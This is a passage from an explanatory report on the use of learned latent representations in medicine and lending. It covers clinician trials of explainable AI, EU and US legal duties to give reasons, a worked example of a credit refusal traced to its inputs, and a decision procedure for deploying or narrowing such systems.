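Larger studies of clinicians have tested concepts that people could see but not correct. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks for established signs of melanoma, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names the signs it finds and outlines them on the image. A group of 116 clinicians diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation.

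| | No help | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with wrong diagnoses | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | – | baseline | 12% higher |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis | – | baseline | 18% higher |

The diagnosis produced nearly all the improvement in accuracy. The explanation added 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34), while confidence and trust clearly rose. A doctor who is more confident but no more accurate may be less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

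Agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose by almost five points. The increase was not statistically significant, but the plausible range runs from a drop of one point to a gain of 11, so the study can't rule out a substantial rise in overreliance.

Clinicians trusted the system much more when they agreed with its diagnosis: their average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. When they agreed, trust was also slightly higher if the system gave the same reasons they had given. Matching reasons can therefore increase trust even when both the clinician and the system are wrong.

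A follow-up study had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with the system's diagnosis and then with the explanation added. Adding the explanation raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

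The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference between the studies. The newer system was more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The older system also listed every sign it detected, including those it was unsure of, while the newer one showed only the sign it was most confident about. These all changed at once, so any of them could explain the difference.

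In both studies, the explanations came last, after the clinicians had already seen the images, so some of the 2.8-point gain may come from a second look. The follow-up cites evidence that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before, though that evidence is from radiology. Half of the images showed melanomas, all the lesions had been suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the dermatologists had no patient histories. Most moles seen in a clinic are harmless, so the benefit there could be quite different.

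### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Other clinical studies show how much accuracy can fall when a support system gives a wrong answer. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not track whether the system was right, so asking how sure they felt would not have identified the bad decisions.

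*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a more worrying pattern among trainee radiologists. They read breast images, assigned each one a standard category of suspicion, and recommended what to do next. Some cases came with a wrong risk estimate from an AI model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, the trainees still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. They paired a wrong category with the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

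Concept explanations can help only if doctors act on what they see. A radiologist could correctly reject a concept the model reports and still accept the model's conclusion. A study therefore has to measure the final decision, even if it also measures whether doctors identify the concepts correctly.

Evidence from people without medical training is somewhat more favorable. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no help, with a prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved performance. However, a patient trying to understand a report may have much more to gain from an explanation than a radiologist does.

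Direct tests with clinicians are still uncommon. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, reports that few evaluated explanations with the people who would read the scans.

### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how people cope with longer lists of concepts. They recruited 125 people online and asked them to mark which concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", were present in photographs of places. Each concept had a weight for each of four kinds of place, and the weights of the marked concepts were added to give each kind a score. The kind with the highest score was supposed to match the model's answer.

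| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images, no concepts | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People shown more concepts took longer and missed a larger share of the concepts. They predicted the model's answer about equally well with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only slightly better than people who saw only ten example images for each place.

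Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on participants' preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The performance figures show no cutoff at 32, and recognition had already dropped considerably by 16. Participants also marked every concept individually, which a busy doctor probably wouldn't do. A list closer to eight concepts seems safer for a tool that relies on people noticing errors.

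Bogani and colleagues cited this study when they limited their models to six concepts. A hospital could likewise show only a few dimensions of a longer ECG code, but then nobody could catch an error in the hidden dimensions.

Professionals may want even less detail than they can handle. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports on radiologists who tried simulated tools for judging how far a cancer has spread. They said they were more likely to adopt a tool with any of the explanations than one without, but many felt that the two more detailed kinds were not worth the effort to interpret. They wanted to choose the level of detail themselves, which would let a doctor open the full list only for a doubtful case.

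### What an operator gains

Readable features mainly help an operator by giving them a chance to catch some of the model's errors. This is most likely when the display shows a few concepts the operator can check against the image, when the operator is unsure of the answer and willing to make corrections, and when correct concepts reliably lead to a correct decision. Even then, the randomized comparisons have not shown that correctable concepts beat a plain label overall. People's trust and confidence can also rise without any improvement in their decisions, so the features are not a reason to trust the model more.

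A hospital that wants to test this with its own staff needs many cases the model gets wrong. In the email and sparrow tasks, each group of about 85 people made only about 170 decisions on such cases. At around 60% accuracy, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even before accounting for repeated decisions by the same person. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would require about 740 such decisions per group, or 37 model errors for each of 20 doctors.

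Including that many errors makes the model look worse than it is, so doctors may become more suspicious of it than they would be in practice. The hospital can limit this by mixing the errors into a larger set of ordinary cases spread over several weeks. It should then weight the two accuracy scores by the model's real error rate, as in the example with the new scanner, and work out how far the model's accuracy could fall before the doctors would be better off without it.

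## Deciding whether to rely on the representation, and giving reasons to those affected

A hospital or bank that has run these checks still has to decide whether to use the representation and what to tell the patients or applicants affected. Both decisions depend partly on legal duties. Some of these duties concern how often a system is wrong and for whom, while others concern whether staff can interpret an output and explain a decision. A very accurate system can therefore still breach a legal duty if staff can't explain its decisions.

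### European rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including biometric identification and evaluating people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated).

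The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The table lists their main duties, based on the European Commission's current texts of *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*.

| Article | Performance | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 13: provider's instructions | Expected accuracy, what could change it and, when appropriate, results for specific groups | Where applicable, information that helps staff interpret and explain the output |
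| 14: human oversight | Ability to spot anomalies, override the output and stop the system | Knowledge of the system's limits, correct interpretation of its output, awareness of overreliance |
| 26: deployer's duties | Representative input data, monitoring, suspending use if a risk appears | Competent, trained overseers; telling people that the system is in use |
| 86: right to explanation | – | Clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

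None of these articles requires readable latent dimensions. A provider could probably satisfy Article 13 by explaining what a risk score of 0.8 means and how often such scores are wrong. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. They can do that by comparing the pictures, without interpreting the embedding.

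Article 86 is more demanding, but it has large gaps. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whose risk score comes from an ordinary diagnostic device has no right under it. It has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a high-risk classification that starts only in December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only after a significant design change, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that refuses someone in 2028 using a model first sold in 2026 may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86.

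Data protection law gives people a right to information about certain fully automated decisions, which covers some of these cases. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer refused a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula is not enough to satisfy this right. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

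### Guidance on medical devices

Medical regulators put more weight on performance. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator issued joint principles on transparency for machine learning devices. They define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can follow the principles without being able to explain every latent dimension.

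US law exempts some software from device regulation if it advises doctors and they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images or signals, so the FDA still regulates a model that analyzes ECGs, however readable its factors are.

In Europe, manufacturers already have to show that a medical device performs as intended and benefits patients. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025) explains how the AI Act adds to these requirements, although the 2026 regulation has made its dates outdated. That regulation also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties for products whose own laws protect people equally well, so the Act's duties on medical devices could be reduced before they take effect.

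### US law on refusing credit

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew dozens of guidance documents through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Two of them had explained how this duty applies to complex algorithms. The Bureau objected that much of its guidance went beyond the statutes, but it did not dispute any particular point in these two. The notice could not change the Act or the regulation.

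In April 2026, the CFPB amended the regulation. According to its summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule provides that the Act does not cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. It removes one legal incentive to compare error rates between groups, but lenders still have to give reasons.

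The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to give reasons that accurately describe factors it actually scored, without leaving out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. America's Credit Unions, in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, quotes the regulation as saying that it is not sufficient to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

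### A refusal traced back to its inputs

Suppose a bank compresses each application into a latent code, and latent 7 decides the outcome. All the numbers in this example are invented. Latent 7 mixes the debt ratio $D$ (monthly debt payments as a percentage of income) with the number of credit applications $A$ in the past six months:

$$z_7 = \frac{D}{10} + \frac{A}{2}$$

The bank refuses anyone with a value above 6. One applicant has a debt ratio of 45% and has made five applications, so her value is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7.

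"Latent 7 was high" is accurate but almost certainly not a usable reason. The applicant learns little more from it than that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the credit bureau had wrongly recorded two of the five applications, she couldn't know that the mistake mattered. Renaming the dimension "credit stress" wouldn't help, because she still couldn't tell whether to dispute the record or pay down debt. A usable reason would look more like "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", which appears on the official sample notice reproduced by CustomsMobile.

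The bank therefore has to trace latent 7 back to its inputs. The commentary allows two ways of choosing which reasons to give. The bank can compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she did worst relative to that group. Here the bank applies both methods to the inputs of latent 7.

| Comparison group | Average debt ratio | Average applications | Added by her debt | Added by her applications |
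|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 42% | 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| All applicants | 25% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The applicant's main problem is recent applications when she is compared with people who only just passed, and debt when she is compared with all applicants. Both results are arithmetically correct, but they answer different questions, roughly why she missed the cutoff and what is unusual about her.

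With two inputs, the bank can list both. But a code used in practice may depend on dozens, and if the notice has room for only four, which four the applicant sees can depend on the choice of comparison group.

The bank could also tell her what would have changed the result. With three applications instead of five, her value would have been 6 and she would have passed. A debt ratio of 35% would have had the same effect. This comes close to what the Court of Justice suggested, and it is probably more useful to her than either ranking. But it depends on the cutoff, and the bank shouldn't present it as a promise about her next application.

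Real encoders are rarely this simple. Suppose debt and applications also reinforce each other, adding $DA/100$ to latent 7. Compared with the average of all applicants, her value is now higher by 5.25. To divide that between the two inputs, an engineer can change them from the average to hers one at a time, but the order matters:

| Changed first | Share due to debt | Share due to applications |
|---|---|---|
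| Debt | 2.40 | 2.85 |
| Applications | 3.00 | 2.25 |

The main reason now depends on the order, even though the comparison group is the same. Shapley values, a common attribution method, average over the possible orders and give 2.70 for debt and 2.55 for applications. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but a gap of 0.15 is a poor basis for telling someone that debt mattered more.

The bank should choose its comparison group and method before it sees any results, and use them for every applicant. When two reasons come out nearly equal, the bank should report both. It should also test the reasons by changing the input and running the whole system again. If lowering the number of applications doesn't improve her result, the notice shouldn't give applications as a reason. This test is much easier for credit than for chest X-rays, because credit inputs are entries in a table that an engineer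 can change one at a time. Some entries are linked, though, so the changed application still has to describe a plausible person.

### The case for relying on validated outcomes

One option is to rely on evidence that the code works, without explaining it. The philosopher Alex John London defends this for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that careful tests of accuracy can matter more than an explanation that may itself be wrong. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

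This argument works only if someone can observe the outcomes. In a trial, a hospital can give everyone an ultrasound, including patients the model classifies as healthy, and count the cases the model missed. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can check only its approvals unless it lends to some of those people anyway. Even if the bank could check every refusal, US law would still require it to give reasons.

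### Readable latents with a simple rule

A developer can instead keep the learned representation, name its dimensions and combine them in a short weighted sum. This suits recordings such as ECGs, where the standard measurements miss useful information. Staff can see how much each dimension contributed, and an auditor can spot a suspicious dimension.

The simple rule may reduce accuracy, as it did with the Boston ECG code. The names also have to pass tests with readers, and a name that passes may still be useless in a refusal letter, as "credit stress" would be.

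### Rudin's argument for measured variables

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that don't need a separate explanation. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. If it doesn't always match, some people will receive wrong explanations, and nobody can easily tell who they are.

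She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She writes that complex models often do no better than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful variables and have been carefully prepared. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

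Critics of this position have several replies:

- Simple models aren't always readable. Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with very many or heavily processed inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.
- Readable models don't always help people catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a small model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes.
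- Some inputs have no adequate list of measured variables. In UK Biobank, an ECG code explained more about the heart than seven standard measurements did. Rudin does offer interpretable designs for images, which compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but someone still has to check whether people read those comparisons correctly.

The last reply is strongest for heartbeats and scans, and very weak for the credit example, where the bank had already measured the debt ratio and the number of applications and the code only mixed them together. A scorecard with separate points for each would make tracing unnecessary. For data like this, the developer should have to show that the code beats a good scorecard on new applicants by enough to justify the extra difficulty.

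With a scorecard, the lender would still have to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the reasons. The first version of latent 7 was already a weighted sum, and comparing with the two groups still produced different answers. Using measured variables does remove the doubt about what a factor means, and leaving out interactions removes the problem of order.

### Using the code for screening only

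The last option is to use the code to select cases for a closer look, and to decide those cases on other grounds. If an ECG model flags a possible weak heart, the doctor can order an ultrasound. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary scan rather than the wrong treatment, and the ultrasound gives the doctor findings to explain to the patient.

The danger is in the cases the code doesn't flag. If doctors stop ordering ultrasounds for patients with low scores, a low score in effect becomes the final decision. A hospital can check for missed cases by scanning a random sample of low-scoring patients.

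Lenders that use automated screening for credit applications must still give reasons for refusals. Under the CFPB's commentary, if an applicant fails an automated first stage, the reasons must come from that stage. If the score falls in a gray area and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A bank could avoid explaining latent 7 only by making sure it never contributes to a refusal.

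### A decision procedure

The organization should first write down what decisions it will use the code to make and for whom, what staff would do without the code, and who is owed a reason. It can then choose between the options and decide how to respond to each failed check.

| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| With the code, decisions on local cases are worse than current practice | Stop |
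| Accuracy collapses when hospital and disease are no longer correlated, or at a hospital left out of training | Stop until the developer fixes it and repeats the test |
| The law requires reasons, and the stated reasons fail when an engineer changes the inputs | Stop using the code for those decisions |
| The code loses what one task, type of recording or group of people needs | Narrow: exclude those cases and give them an equally good alternative |
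| Staff accept too many wrong answers | Narrow: have them decide before they see the output, or use the code only for screening, and test again |
| Correcting named concepts makes decisions worse | Narrow: turn corrections off and stop presenting the concepts as reasons |
| Readers can't agree on a dimension's name, or can't predict its effect | Narrow: use a number instead of the name, and don't use the dimension in explanations |
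| Retraining finds different factors | Narrow: freeze the encoder and make no claim that its factors are real |
| Outsiders could link embeddings to patients | Narrow: protect them like the original records and don't share them as anonymous |
| The code reveals the hospital or a patient's sex, but measured use is low and error rates are similar | Monitor error rates for each site and group |
| Too few cases to tell whether a group has more errors | Monitor, collect more cases and set a date to decide |

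The responses differ because the failures do different amounts of harm. A dimension without a good name does little harm in a screening tool that doctors have tested against ultrasound, but it can make the whole system unusable if it appears in a refusal letter. A loss of accuracy matters in both cases.

Monitoring should mean that a specific person tracks a specific figure, and that use stops when the figure reaches a set level. The audit's figures for encoding, use and subgroup error are a good starting point. Article 26 will also require deployers in Europe to suspend a system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

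Passing the checks once doesn't cover later versions or other places. What has to be repeated depends on what changed:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New or retrained encoder | Everything; withdraw the names of the dimensions until they pass again |
| Same encoder, new decision model | Accuracy, errors by group, which factors the decision uses, and the reasons given |
| New cutoff | Rates of missed cases and false alarms, and the group that "only just passed" |
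| New scanner, ECG machine or data supplier | Results on reference cases, accuracy, and whether the code now reveals the machine |
| New hospital or region | Accuracy and errors by group on local cases, hidden signatures, and how local staff use the output |

Moving a cutoff can change the reasons for a refusal, which is easy to forget. If the bank in the example raised its limit from 6 to 6.5, the people who only just passed would probably have more debt or more applications than those who only just passed before. The bank would still refuse the applicant, whose value is 7, but the main reason could change even though she and the encoder had not.

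An update can also change the legal position. The FDA can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for changing a model and testing the changes, so a retrained encoder that stays within the plan needs no new application. In Europe, older high-risk systems will lose their exemption if their design changes significantly. A provider that replaces the encoder after the new dates should therefore find out, before releasing the update, whether regulators would consider the replacement a significant change.
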